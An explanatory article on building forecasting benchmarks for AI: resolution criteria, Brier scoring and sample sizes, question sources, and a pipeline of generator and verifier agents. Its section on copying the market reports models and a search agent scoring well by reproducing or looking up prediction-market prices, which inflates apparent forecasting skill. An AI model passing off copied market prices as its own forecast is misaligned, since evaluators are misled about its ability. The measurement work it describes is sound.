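# Automatically Generating Resolvable Questions for AI Evaluation and Forecasting Benchmarks

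## What makes a question resolvable, and why so many are needed

Automatic question generation uses language models to write tests for AI systems. Much of the work concerns forecasting, where one model writes questions about future events, other models give each event a probability, and the outcomes later determine the answers. Models also write tests whose answers exist from the start, such as reading questions about a document. In both cases, the appeal is that models can write many questions quickly. A forecasting test in particular needs hundreds or thousands of questions before its scores mean much, and good questions are slow to write by hand.

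Metaculus, an online platform where people publish probabilities for future events, sets the standard that a community reading a question's terms should be able to agree, before and after the event, on whether the outcome satisfies them. "Will the economy improve?" fails this standard because it doesn't specify the country, the measure, the size of the improvement or the date. Two people could agree about every economic statistic of the coming year and still answer it differently.

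A first fix is to specify an event and a threshold, as in "Will real US gross domestic product (GDP), the country's output after inflation, grow at an annual rate of at least 4% in the fourth quarter of 2026?" This question is still ambiguous because it doesn't specify which estimate of GDP to use. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), the US agency that measures GDP, normally publishes three for each quarter. For the third quarter of 2026, its advance estimate of growth was 3.4%, and its second estimate, published in *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), was 4.3%. The same question about that quarter would have resolved to no under the first estimate and yes under the second.

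A question must name its source, down to the particular release. Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* has question writers decide whether they want to forecast what the source will publish or the "true answer" that the source stands in for. The platform assumes the true answer unless the writer specifies otherwise. Because GDP estimates are revised over time, committing to one publication is safer for GDP questions.

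The question also needs a deadline. BEA's *Release Schedule* lists the advance estimate for the fourth quarter for 8:30 a.m. on January 28, 2027. The criteria need to include a time zone, because January 28 ends fourteen hours earlier in Tokyo than in Washington. Metaculus assumes Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) if the author doesn't specify one.

A question can become hard or impossible to resolve if its source fails. In the autumn of 2025, a US government shutdown stopped much of the country's statistical work, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis canceled its advance estimate of third-quarter GDP. An "initial" estimate replaced the usual first two releases on December 23 (BEA, 2025). If a question had asked whether the advance estimate would show 4% growth, one careful reader would have recorded no, since no such estimate ever showed it. Another would have thrown the question out, and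 a third would have used the December figure. The shutdown also left a gap in the unemployment data that waiting longer would not have fixed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics could not collect the October 2025 household data afterwards, so it never published that month's unemployment rate, as Bloomberg's *BLS Cancels October Jobs Report After Missed Data in Shutdown* (2025) reported.

With those cases in mind, the question might end up like this:

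> Will real US GDP grow at an annual rate of 4.0% or more in the fourth quarter of 2026, according to the first estimate that BEA publishes? Later revisions do not count. The first estimate counts under whatever name BEA gives it, provided it appears by 23:59 UTC on March 31, 2027. If none has appeared by then, the question is void. Forecasts close at 23:59 UTC on January 27, 2027.

This version passes what Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* call the clairvoyance test, after the political scientist Philip Tetlock. A question passes if a clairvoyant could tell you definitively whether its criteria came true. But a question this precise is also narrow. Someone who asked whether the economy would improve probably cared about jobs and wages too, and one quarter's GDP growth covers little of that. For broad themes, the guidelines recommend several narrow questions instead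 of one.

A *forecasting question* is about an event whose outcome is unknown as of the forecast date. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) expresses the task as estimating P(Z = 1 | *I*ₜ), where Z is 1 if the answer turns out to be yes and *I*ₜ is the information available before the time of the forecast, *t*, which must fall before the resolution date. The *resolution criteria* specify which outcomes count as which answer, the source used to check, and the deadline. To *resolve* a question is to record its answer under those criteria.

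To *annul* a question is to discard it because nobody can determine the answer. Metaculus uses the word only for questions with faulty wording or assumptions, and uses "ambiguous" when the facts remain unclear. AI benchmarks tend to merge the two categories. *CruxBench* (2026), which measures how well models find information, instructs the model that resolves its questions to return a single "not resolvable" flag if data are missing, the criteria are unclear, or conflicting evidence cannot be reconciled.

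The *base rate* of a question set is the share of its questions that resolve yes. A model's *training cutoff* is the date at which its training data supposedly end. In a *backtest*, researchers ask a model to forecast, from some past date, events whose outcomes they already know. This gives immediate results but allows *leakage*, which is any route by which information about the answer reaches the model. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) also points out that a fixed question set loses value as models with later cutoffs arrive. A *live benchmark* avoids both problems by asking only about events that have not yet happened, but researchers must wait for the outcomes. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is a live benchmark that released 1,000 new questions every two weeks.

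### Scoring a forecast

Most of this work uses the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, with yes coded as 1 and no as 0. Lower scores are better. Suppose a model gives three events probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, and only the first event happens. The squared errors are 0.01, 0.36 and 0.04, which average to a Brier score of about 0.137. The rule is *strictly proper*, which means forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting the probability they believe.

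A forecaster who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25, and people often take that as the mark of ignorance. It is too generous a yardstick for most question sets. Let a share *b* of the questions resolve yes, and let a forecaster give the probability *b* every time. On the yes questions the squared error is (1 − *b*)², and on the no questions it is *b*². The average is

*b*(1 − *b*)² + (1 − *b*)*b*² = *b*(1 − *b*).

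A forecaster who always gives the base rate as the probability gets a Brier score of 0.25 when the base rate is 50%, 0.21 when it is 30%, and 0.09 when it is 10%. A model that scores 0.12 has therefore shown some skill if the base rate is 50%, but has done worse than this forecaster if it is 10%.

*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the company FutureSearch that used language models to write and resolve 1,499 questions. About 29% of the answers were yes, so always forecasting that rate would have given a Brier score of 0.207. The paper breaks each model's Brier score down into calibration error (how far the stated probabilities stray from the observed frequencies), minus refinement (how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't), plus *b*(1 − *b*), where *b*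 is the share of yes answers. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the best forecaster tested, these parts were 0.013, 0.085 and 0.207, which give its score of 0.134 up to rounding. The last part is the same for every model that answers the set. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), which draws 3,000 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket, accordingly compares its Brier scores with a base-rate reference.

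### Why one question says so little

A forecast of 70% may have been exactly right even if the event doesn't happen, because we observe only one outcome and never the probability behind it. Forecasts differ in this way from answers on a spelling test, where each word has a right answer and a mistake shows something about the speller.

Suppose every event in a set has a true chance of 70%. One forecaster says 70% each time and another says 60%.

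| | Score of the 70% forecast | Score of the 60% forecast | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens (70% of the time) | 0.09 | 0.16 | +0.07 |
| Event does not happen (30%) | 0.49 | 0.36 | −0.13 |
| Expected score | 0.21 | 0.22 | +0.01 |

The better forecaster gains 0.01 per question on average, but the gap on any single question is either +0.07 or −0.13. Its standard deviation is about 0.092, nine times the average gap. Averaging over *n* independent questions gives a standard error of 0.092/√*n*. At about 320 questions, the expected gap equals 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for statistical significance. Even then, the observed gap will fall short of the threshold by chance in about half of all such sets. Reaching it four times in five (80% power) requires about 660 questions.

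With a smaller set of questions, the worse forecaster can come out ahead. This occurs whenever fewer than 65% of the events happen. With 100 questions, the chance of that is about 12%.

The example is simplified, since real questions do not share one true probability. Nikos Bosse had earlier simulated a more varied case in *Comparing two forecasters in an ideal world*, published in the journal of the forecasting platform Metaculus. He drew true probabilities evenly between 0 and 1 and compared a perfect forecaster with copies whose forecasts included random noise. He used a different proper score, based on logarithms, and reached much the same conclusion. With 100 questions, even a fairly large difference in skill was statistically significant less than half the time. In a 50-question tournament, a forecaster whose probabilities were off by 6.5 percentage points on average beat the perfect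 one about 24% of the time.

These figures assume that both forecasters answer the same questions and that the analyst compares them question by question. If the two forecasters in the table answered separate sets, chance differences between the sets would add noise to the comparison, and 80% power would take about 3,300 questions each. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on a forecasting system, similarly notes that separate confidence intervals for two Brier scores make it hard to detect a forecaster who is slightly better on every question, while a paired comparison can detect the difference.

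Strong forecasters also tend to differ by less than the gap between 70% and 60%. *Foresight Arena* (2026) is a benchmark for forecasting agents, which are language models that work in several steps and can use tools such as web search. It estimates that when simulated agents' scores differ from the market consensus by 0.003 to 0.008, detecting the difference with 80% power takes between 2,200 and 15,500 predictions.

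Questions are also seldom independent. Suppose the 660 questions come in groups of ten, each group about a single news story, with a correlation of just 0.1 between the score gaps within a group. By the standard correction for clustered samples, they carry about as much information as 350 independent questions.

### Five aims that get in each other's way

Having many questions helps only if the questions are good. Bosse and colleagues list five aims for a question set. The questions should be *unambiguous*, with criteria that someone can check in practice. The system should *resolve them accurately*. They should be *difficult* enough that scores keep improving with more intelligence and effort, up to high levels of both. They should be *consequential*, so that they require skills useful in forecasts that matter. And they should be *diverse* in topic and in the reasoning they require, partly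 to limit the correlation just described.

Even a small error rate in the recorded answers can nearly triple the number of questions a test needs. In the example of the 70% and 60% forecasters, if 5% of the recorded answers are wrong, at random and equally often for yes and no, the recorded frequency of yes drops from 70% to 68%. The expected gap then shrinks from 0.01 to 0.006, and the number of questions needed for 80% power rises from about 660 to about 1,900.

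The aims conflict in several ways. Questions about published numbers, such as whether a share price will exceed some figure on some date, are the easiest to make unambiguous. But no forecaster should expect to beat an efficient market consistently, and a question on which nobody can do better than the market price does not measure skill. Important questions tend to be about slow processes, but a benchmark needs its answers within months. Bosse and colleagues found that when a large institution had announced a plan, questions on whether it would happen within three months almost always resolved no. If a set consists mostly of such questions, its base rate is close to zero, and a forecaster who always gives a low probability will appear highly skilled.

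Choosing consequential questions also makes the set less diverse, because news coverage clusters around important stories. Of the 1,499 questions, 121 concerned the diplomacy of the Gaza war, and a single development in the talks could decide many of them at once. Exact wording also doesn't guarantee an accurate answer, since an obscure administrative decision may leave little public trace whichever way it goes. When these goals conflict, it is probably better to compromise on difficulty or consequence, which come in degrees, than on resolvability, because a question that nobody can settle yields no score.

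Forecasting platforms balance these aims by hand, but the work is slow. Volunteer moderators at Metaculus typically take a week or two to approve a suitable question, and the platform's policy is to reject any question that would need more than about 15 minutes of staff time to resolve, unless it is important enough. Bosse and colleagues hired an expert forecaster to resolve 100 of their questions carefully. Even with AI assistance, each question took 13 minutes on average, and the slowest took 55. At that rate, 660 questions would take more than 140 hours to resolve, in addition to the time needed to write them.

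Tests of abilities other than forecasting do not have to wait for an outcome, but whoever generates the questions has to write a correct answer key at the same time. These tests also need many questions. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) examined the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and found that the test had too few questions to distinguish four of the nine pairs of adjacently ranked models with 80% power. The number rose to six after accounting for the similarity of questions within a subject.

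## Choosing where the questions come from

A system that writes hundreds of questions needs a steady supply of events to ask about. Builders have mostly used data series, calendars of scheduled announcements, prediction markets and news articles. The choice of source determines much about the resulting question set, including its topics and base rate.

### Templates filled from data series

A template is a question with blanks. A program fills the blanks with values from a database, such as a country and a date, and later reads the answer from the same database. Someone has to get the wording right only once, and the program can then generate a nearly endless supply of questions.

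ForecastBench has used templates since its first version in 2024. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, print three template questions from the round of September 28, 2025:

- "will Summer McIntosh still hold the world record for 400m individual medley" on October 28, according to Wikipedia?
- "Will there be more 'Riots' in the Philippines for the 30 days before" December 27 than in an average 30 days of the past year or so?
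- "Will the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland's 30-year expected inflation rate have increased" a year from now?

The riot counts come from ACLED (Armed Conflict Location and Event Data), which records protests, riots and battles around the world. The inflation series comes from FRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's database of economic statistics.

In the 2024 version, Karger and colleagues asked each template question for eight dates, from one week to ten years ahead. They also paired questions to ask how likely both events were to happen, or one without the other. A bank of 6,435 single questions gave about 6.2 million pairs.

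Numbers like these don't measure variety. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the bank's breakdown by topic after the removal of low-quality questions, and 3,220 of the remaining 6,402 came from ACLED. Pairing made the imbalance worse, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of questions, and 84% of the possible pairs combined two ACLED questions. Karger and colleagues drew equally from every source for each set they released, so the sets were much less lopsided than the bank. But the ACLED questions were still very similar to each other. They asked whether a count of violent events or protests would rise in some place by some date, and a forecaster can do fairly well on them by extrapolating from past counts. That skill is real, but it doesn't help much in judging whether a ceasefire will hold.

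The pseudonymous analyst Dominus reports in *The Copier Line* (2026) that a ForecastBench round had 500 questions by August 2026. Half came from forecasting sites and half from ACLED, FRED, Wikipedia, Yahoo! Finance and the data aggregator DBnomics, the same five data sources as in 2024. The forecasting sites have changed more. Kalshi, a federally regulated US prediction market, now supplies questions. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (Chai, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of whether SpaceX would launch more than 14 times in August 2026. The RAND Forecasting Initiative, another supplier, has closed, and a notice on its question page *will ACLED record 10,000 or more fatalities due to battles in Yemen?* (2023) describes the whole site as a permanent archive.

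### Calendars of scheduled events

Statistics offices, central banks and listed companies announce their release dates in advance. A question about one of these releases already has a source and a date, which is much of what it needs to be resolvable.

*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) introduces FABench, a benchmark that turns scheduled releases into questions. FABench came out in October 2026, but its questions are posed as of July 1, 2026. An agent picks releases due after that date from calendars published before it. A template supplies the wording, and a fixed rule supplies the threshold. For economic statistics, the threshold is the latest first-release value. The UK's first estimate of GDP growth for the first quarter was 0.6%, so the question became whether the first estimate for the second quarter would exceed 0.6%. The Office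 for National Statistics published the answer on August 13.

The threshold rule differs for other releases. For a central bank, the threshold is its current interest rate. For company earnings, it is the midpoint of the company's guidance, or the previous year's earnings per share if the company gave none. For a film's opening weekend, Wang and colleagues use its predecessor's opening.

A fixed rule keeps the outcome from influencing the question. Someone who already knew that growth was 0.3% might unintentionally pick a threshold close to it, such as 0.4%, and a model could then learn that the true figure is usually near the number in the question. But a fixed rule doesn't balance the yes and no answers. Of the 287 questions in FABench's first release, including some from a prediction market, 62% resolved yes.

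The threshold also sets the difficulty. Suppose informed forecasters expect growth of 0.4%, and the published figure is normally distributed around this with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. Growth will then exceed 0.4% about half the time, 0.6% about 16% of the time, and 1.0% about 0.1% of the time. A slightly optimistic forecaster who expects 0.5% will have a worse Brier score than the informed forecasters, on average by the squared difference between the optimist's probability and the true one.

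| Threshold | True chance of yes | Optimist's forecast | Average cost of the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 50% | 69% | 0.037 |
| 0.6% | 16% | 31% | 0.022 |
| 1.0% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.00002 |

The same mistake worsens a forecaster's expected score about 1,500 times as much at a threshold of 0.4% as at 1.0%. The coin-toss question at 0.4% therefore separates the two forecasters best, even though the better one can expect a score no better than 0.25 on it. A question set full of remote thresholds would be of little use for ranking forecasters.

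Using the last published value as the threshold gives no control over how far the threshold is from expectations. If the previous quarter was unusually strong, the threshold will be well above what forecasters expect for the next one. Company guidance is probably a better basis, because it changes with expectations.

A builder can also avoid the threshold by asking for the number itself. FutureX, a live benchmark that draws questions about the coming week from 195 websites, includes such questions at its highest difficulty level. *Futurex Online*, its question file for late August 2026, has one on the exact revenue that the electronics company Keysight would report. Numeric answers need their own scoring rule because the Brier score for yes-or-no questions doesn't apply to them.

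Drawing questions from calendars favors the institutions that publish them. Finance and economics account for 142 of FABench's 287 questions. Wang and colleagues also had an agent search news and event listings for one-off events, such as drug approvals and product launches, and they allowed only one main question per family of related events.

### Prediction markets

On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as an estimate of the event's probability. A market question comes with written resolution criteria and a human forecast, and the site later resolves it.

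Chai and colleagues use such questions in Polymarket-Sim, a live benchmark that gives results within two or three days. Each day they select 30 Polymarket events that should resolve the next day, based on trading volume. They later drop events whose outcomes traders already considered nearly certain before the forecasts were due. The market price provides a baseline for judging the models' scores. On 126 questions from August 31 to September 5, 2026, it had a Brier score of 0.134, and the best model, their own DeepForecaster-PPO, scored 0.147.

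This baseline is less reliable when trading is thin. Diercks, Katz and Wright (2026), in *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets*, judge Kalshi's prices a valuable benchmark for expectations about the economy. But the 33 questions that Wang and colleagues took from Polymarket had a median lifetime trading volume of about $10,400, and one had only $732. The contract's terms also have to match the question's. Wang and colleagues linked 21 of their own questions to Polymarket contracts on the same events, and only 2 had identical terms. The other 19 differed in the settling source or in what happened after a postponement, so the price was a forecast of something slightly different.

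The questions on prediction markets also reflect traders' interests. Paleka and colleagues note that Polymarket leans toward sports and cryptocurrency prices, while Manifold, where people bet play money, has many personal questions such as "Will I go to the gym today?" In ForecastBench's 2024 question bank, 468 of the 914 Polymarket questions were about sports.

The base rate can also vary with the source. In an earlier FABench run, with questions posed mostly as of March 1, 2026, 22% of 300 Polymarket questions resolved yes, while 63% of 232 agent-written questions did. Always forecasting each set's base rate would have given a Brier score of about 0.17 on the Polymarket questions and 0.23 on the agent-written ones, so raw scores on the two sets can't be compared directly.

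### When a model copies the market

If a market price is accurate enough to be a good baseline, a model can also score well by copying it. For ForecastBench's Tournament leaderboard, Bastani and colleagues gave models the current market forecast along with each market question. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did best on these questions. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices, and it submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions.

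Dominus later calculated how much seeing the price helped models. ForecastBench's organizers run their own baseline models twice on the same questions, once with the price in the prompt and once without. The Brier Index rescales the Brier score so that always answering 50% earns 50 and perfect forecasts earn 100. On this index, the median score was 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have earned 70.9.

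Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the market price in their prompts, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. This doesn't prove that any particular entrant copied the price, because half of the market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, and on those a sound independent forecast looks much like a copy.

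People can also rely on the market price. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) compares models with superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. The superforecasters also had access to the market prices, and some of their written explanations refer to those prices.

A model that can search the web may find the market price even if the prompt leaves it out. Chai and colleagues describe an agent that had to forecast whether anyone would say "Leprechaun" in an episode of the series *President Curtis*. Its forecast started at 4%, then rose to 95% after it read that a central character was half-leprechaun and found a high price for yes on Polymarket, which it explicitly used in its forecast. The answer was yes, but the score doesn't show how much of the forecast was the agent's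 own work. Wang and colleagues block 14 prediction-market domains for this reason, although a news story that quotes the odds could still get through.

Paleka and colleagues suggest measuring a model's edge over the crowd instead. With a forecast *p*, a market price *m* and an outcome *y*, one such measure is

(*m* − *y*)² − (*p* − *y*)².

A model that copies the price has *p* = *m* and scores zero, so the builder can give models the price. ForecastBench's main leaderboard now adjusts its market scores on this principle, using the price on the day the forecasts are due, which is ten days more recent than the one in the prompt.

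### News articles

For an event with no release date and no market, a builder usually starts from a *seed*, a piece of text such as a news article. The *generator*, the model that writes the questions, works from that seed. Without one, it has only its training data, which may be months old. If asked for a question about central banks, it may well write one about whether the US Federal Reserve will cut rates this year.

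A news article gives a question generator details about a specific event. Before the Bank of Korea's meeting on July 16, 2026, public information included a split vote on its committee, guidance from its governor and accelerating inflation. A generator given a report on these can ask whether the bank will raise its 2.50% base rate on that date. When Wang and colleagues asked about that meeting, models without search tools put the chance of no change at 60% to 83%, based on a long run of earlier meetings that had left the rate unchanged, but the bank raised it. FutureSearch, which seeds its generator with news, argues that very few of its questions can be answered by extrapolating a trend in this way.

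But news coverage leaves a lot out. Reporters write about what happened and seldom about uninteresting things that didn't happen. This bias matters most when the seed article already reports the outcome. Paleka and colleagues point out that a company soon drops out of the news after it shuts down, so a generator working from later articles is unlikely to ask about its revenue, even though "zero" would be a valid answer. Large stories also crowd out small ones, as the Gaza talks did in FutureSearch's set.

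FABench gives a rough idea of what else is missing from the news. Wang and colleagues let models research the same questions with an archive of English-language news and some Wikipedia pages, or with that archive plus the web. In technology, health and culture, the archive alone raised scores by about 1.7 to 3.5 points on the Brier Index, and the archive plus the web raised them by 4.0 to 6.3. In finance and economics, the web added nothing. Wang and colleagues suggest that the decisive facts about a product launch or a drug approval are often on company and regulators' pages, which a news archive may not contain. The evidence is weak, because technology, health and culture have only 67 questions between them. But a generator that reads only the news will probably overlook events that only those pages mention.

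To train their forecasting model, Chai and colleagues used about 800 web sources across finance, politics, sports, technology and entertainment as seeds for questions. They had a language model write questions that a reader of each source would naturally ask, with answers due three to seven days after the forecast.

### Choosing for a particular test

A builder should first decide what comparison the set has to support. To compare models with people, the builder should start with market questions, require a minimum trading volume, and measure scores against the market price. If the aim is only to rank models, calendars are probably the best base, with thresholds close to what forecasters expected beforehand. Seeds, preferably from more than the news, can then add one-off events that no calendar lists. Templates can easily generate enough questions to outnumber all the others, so they need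 a cap on each data series, because after a few hundred questions about riot counts, another hundred will reveal little more about a forecaster. A set that mixes sources should also report a separate score and base rate for each, since a change in the mix can otherwise look like a change in skill.

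## From a seed text to a finished question

A news article may suggest many questions about the future, but it rarely comes with a deadline or a rule for deciding the answer. FutureSearch's pipeline adds both in stages, and Bosse and colleagues published its prompts. Most stages rely on *ReAct agents*, which alternate between reasoning and using tools.

The team ran the pipeline between September 27 and October 2, 2025, aiming for questions that would resolve between October 15 and December 31.

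| Stage | Input | Output | Number of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting seeds | News and company forecasts | Texts | 2,500 |
| Proposing rough questions | One seed | Up to seven rough questions, with reasons | 14,073 |
| Refining | One rough question | A title, background and resolution criteria | 14,073 |
| Verifying and removing duplicates | The refined questions | The final set | 1,499 |

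About 11% of the refined questions survived, or 0.6 per seed.

The example below is one of the surviving questions, about whether the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the US Treasury office that administers sanctions, would add "at least five Venezuela-related persons or entities" to its main sanctions list in that period. Bosse and colleagues print only the final question, so the earlier wording and the criteria given here are invented for illustration.

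### Rough questions

The team found 1,800 recent seed articles through GDELT and 200 through Media Cloud, two projects that collect news from around the world, and didn't filter them by topic. The other 500 seeds were explanations of long-term revenue forecasts, one for each company in the S&P 500. The forecasts were for 2030 and 2035, but they could still suggest questions about the next few months. For example, an explanation of Boeing's revenue could lead to a question in the final set about whether the US aviation regulator would raise its limit of 38 new 737 MAX aircraft a month.

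For each seed, an agent researched the subject on the web and proposed *proto-questions*, Bosse and colleagues' term for questions that have a clear subject but are worded too loosely to resolve. The team told the agent to treat the seed only as inspiration. For each question, a sensible forecast had to fall between 5% and 95%, and two good forecasters had to be able to differ by at least 20 percentage points. The agent also had to avoid questions that a forecaster could answer by looking up an existing forecast or an option price.

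The prompt allowed the agent to return no questions for an unpromising seed. The agent averaged 5.6 questions per seed out of a possible seven, so it probably didn't do this often.

Suppose the seed for the sanctions question was a report on US measures against Venezuelan drug gangs. The rough question might have been:

> *Illustration:* Will the US impose sanctions on more Venezuelans for drug trafficking or terrorism this autumn?

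### Why the agents search the web

In earlier experiments, Bosse and colleagues had models propose questions without doing any research. The models wrote plausible-sounding questions that no longer made sense when asked, such as whether a space mission would fly by the end of 2025 when it had already been postponed to 2026. They also invented sources for resolving the questions. The paper gives no error rates for these experiments, so we don't know how much web search improved the questions.

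Web access can improve question generation by letting an agent check whether a question is already settled. Without it, a model whose training data ended in 2024 might ask whether the US would designate the Venezuelan gang Tren de Aragua as a terrorist organization, which the State Department did in February 2025.

Search also helps with details that are unlikely to be in the training data. The agent needs the latest count of measles cases to set a good threshold for a question about them. It also needs to check that a source page exists and when its next update is due before naming it in the question. A seed article supplies some of these details, but a report on a drug trial, for example, may not mention the date of the regulator's decision.

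### Precise criteria

Another agent then turned each rough question into a full one. Bosse and colleagues told it to define every important term, specify time zones, and give start and end dates. If the question concerned a number, the background section had to state its current value. The agent could change thresholds, and the team asked it to pick the most uncertain value, ideally one that would lead to a forecast between 30% and 70%. A person also had to be able to find the answer in about ten minutes.

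The source had to be available by December 31. A recurring publication was acceptable, but a one-off consultancy report on global AI investment was not, because it might not appear. For vague events, the prompt recommended a measurable stand-in. For example, instead of asking whether China and Taiwan will go to war, the agent could ask whether either side will fire more than ten missiles at the other within 24 hours.

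Stand-ins make questions easier to resolve, but they also change what the questions are about. The team told the agent to put quality ahead of faithfulness to the rough question, so some of the original interest could get lost.

The final sanctions question is much narrower than the rough version above. It requires five additions, sets both dates in UTC, and counts only additions under two executive orders, one on terrorism and one on the drug trade. The criteria might have continued:

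> For example, a person or entity is Venezuela-related if its entry on the list gives a Venezuelan nationality, place of birth or address. Additions under other executive orders do not count.

Real criteria are much longer, typically several hundred words according to FutureSearch. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues) prints the criteria for another question from the set, on whether Nigeria's university lecturers' union would declare a nationwide strike lasting at least seven days. The criteria define seven days as 168 uninterrupted hours and specify who can declare a strike for the union. They require an official announcement, confirmed by at least two reputable Nigerian news outlets, and exclude any strike that began before October 15.

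The union began a two-week warning strike on October 13 and suspended it on October 22. One forecasting agent at first concluded that this strike had already met the criteria, then noticed that it had started two days too early to count. No later strike qualified, so the question resolved no. The criteria left little room for dispute, but someone who wanted to know whether a long strike would disrupt Nigerian universities that autumn would have said yes.

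### The verifiers

Next, four *verifiers* examined every refined question, each checking for one kind of fault. The verifiers were separate ReAct agents, each with its own prompt.

| Verifier | What it assessed | Scale | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | Whether more research and better judgment should improve a forecast | Bad, meh, good, great | Great |
| Ambiguity | Whether informed people would agree on the outcome | Bad, meh, good, great | Great |
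| Resolvability | Whether an AI agent could find the answer | Very certainly no, probably no, probably yes, very certainly yes | Very certainly yes |
| Forecast | Whether the outcome was nearly certain | 0 to 100% | None |

These pass marks are strict because the prompts define "good" as good enough for a public forecasting tournament. The pipeline therefore threw away many questions that its verifiers rated usable.

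Following a checklist, the ambiguity verifier checked definitions, dates and thresholds, such as whether a question meant "at least 50%" or "more than 50%". It also looked for technicalities that could make the question resolve contrary to its intent, and estimated how closely ten people reading the same source would agree.

If the question named a source, the resolvability verifier had to open it and report what it currently showed. If the verifier couldn't do this, a later agent probably couldn't either. "Very certainly yes" meant a chance of success above 95%, and "probably yes" meant 50% to 90%.

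The forecast verifier gave each question a probability. Bosse and colleagues had planned to drop questions with forecasts below 2% or above 98% as trivial, but kept them because there were so few. These questions are also useful for detecting overconfidence. If a model gives an event a 1% chance and the event happens, the model has made a serious mistake. A filter based on one model's confidence would remove the questions most likely to reveal such mistakes by that model and others like it.

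The last step grouped similar questions and removed duplicates. The sanctions question passed every step, so it must have received "great" twice and "very certainly yes" once.

### Is checking easier than writing?

The pipeline is based on the assumption that models are better at recognizing a good question than at writing one. Bosse and colleagues call checking "substantially easier", and FutureSearch's *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale* calls it "much easier". *The Future of Facts* (2026), a study of how well models produce and check factual statements, traces the idea to psychology, where recognizing something is easier than recalling it, and to computer science, where, for some problems, checking a solution seems far easier than finding one.

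The study also cites exceptions. Earlier researchers found that the model Qwen-2 was no better at checking answers to a set of factual questions than at producing them, although *The Future of Facts* attributes this to how widely covered the facts were. Others found tasks on which models were worse at checking answers.

The assumption that checking a question is easier than writing one is most convincing when a fault is visible in the text. A writer who has to think about the event, source, threshold and dates all at once can easily forget to specify a time zone, while a verifier with a checklist only has to notice that it is missing.

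The pipeline also doesn't need its verifiers to be right about everything. If they reject a good question, the only loss is the money spent on writing it, whereas a bad question that gets through adds an error to the test. Strict pass marks make sense when candidates are plentiful. But they work only against faults that the verifiers can detect. Here is an invented example with 10,000 refined questions:

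| Type of question | Before checking | Share that pass | After checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 5,000 | 20% | 1,000 |
| Fault the verifiers can detect | 4,800 | 1% | 48 |
| Fault they cannot detect | 200 | 20% | 40 |

The verifiers cut the share of faulty questions from 50% to 8%, but they also reject 80% of the sound questions. Questions with undetectable faults pass as often as sound ones, so their share of the set rises from 2% to 3.7%, and their share of all faulty questions rises from 4% to 45%. Stricter pass marks wouldn't help, because if only 10% of sound questions passed, 10% of the questions with undetectable faults would pass too.

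The sanctions question seems to have had a fault of this kind. Answering it required finding and counting particular additions to OFAC's list over eleven weeks, and Bosse and colleagues found that most agents struggle with databases that require filling in a search form. A verifier could still have concluded that an agent would be able to answer the question, because the list is public and the verifier could open it. The agents that later resolved the question got it wrong. They found no search results reporting the additions, but this was weak evidence because few news outlets cover individual entries on a sanctions list.

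The verifier also had to predict the abilities of an agent "just like yourself". But the resolving agents ran on Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released after the pipeline had finished, so the verifier had no information about how thorough that model would be.

The expert who resolved 100 of the questions by hand annulled three because of problems with their sources. For two of these, the permitted sources never published the necessary data, although the team had told both the refining agent and the resolvability verifier to ensure that they would. The third failed because of the US government shutdown, which began on October 1, while the pipeline was still running. The final set includes a question about how long a shutdown would last, so information about the risk was available, but each verifier checked one question at a time and had no reason to connect a possible shutdown with a question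 about government statistics.

Models also seem to share a more general bias toward expecting change. When various models later forecast the questions, their average probabilities ranged from 37% to 42%, well above the base rate of 29%. The refining agent aimed for outcomes that looked uncertain, so if the models that wrote and checked the questions had the same bias, many of the questions were easier than they seemed.

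Using a different model as the verifier might help. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* uses one model to write up to three questions per article and a different one to filter and rewrite them. Bosse and colleagues specify separate agents, but not separate models. Even different models can have the same weakness if they were trained on much the same text.

Better generators may also make checking harder. *Variation in Verification* (2025) paired 15 models that solved problems with 15 that checked the solutions. As the solvers improved, the checkers accepted nearly all of the correct solutions but had more trouble spotting the incorrect ones. Weak solvers often contradicted themselves, which made their mistakes easy to catch, and stronger solvers did this less. The problems had known answers, but the same could well happen with forecasting questions. A strong generator might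 write clear criteria that depend on a table an agency is about to discontinue, which is harder to notice than a weak generator's missing deadline.

Testing a question on a past period would probably catch more of these faults than asking for another opinion. Before the sanctions question was accepted, an agent could have tried to answer it for July to September, and a person could have checked the agent's count against the official list. This would take more work than reading the criteria and opening the source, but it would test whether an agent can answer the question, which the verifier otherwise has to guess. It wouldn't have revealed the coming shutdown.

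### What each accepted question costs

Because rejected questions also cost money, the cost of an accepted question is the average cost of a candidate divided by the share of candidates accepted. At FutureSearch's yield of about 11%, each accepted question costs roughly as much as nine candidates.

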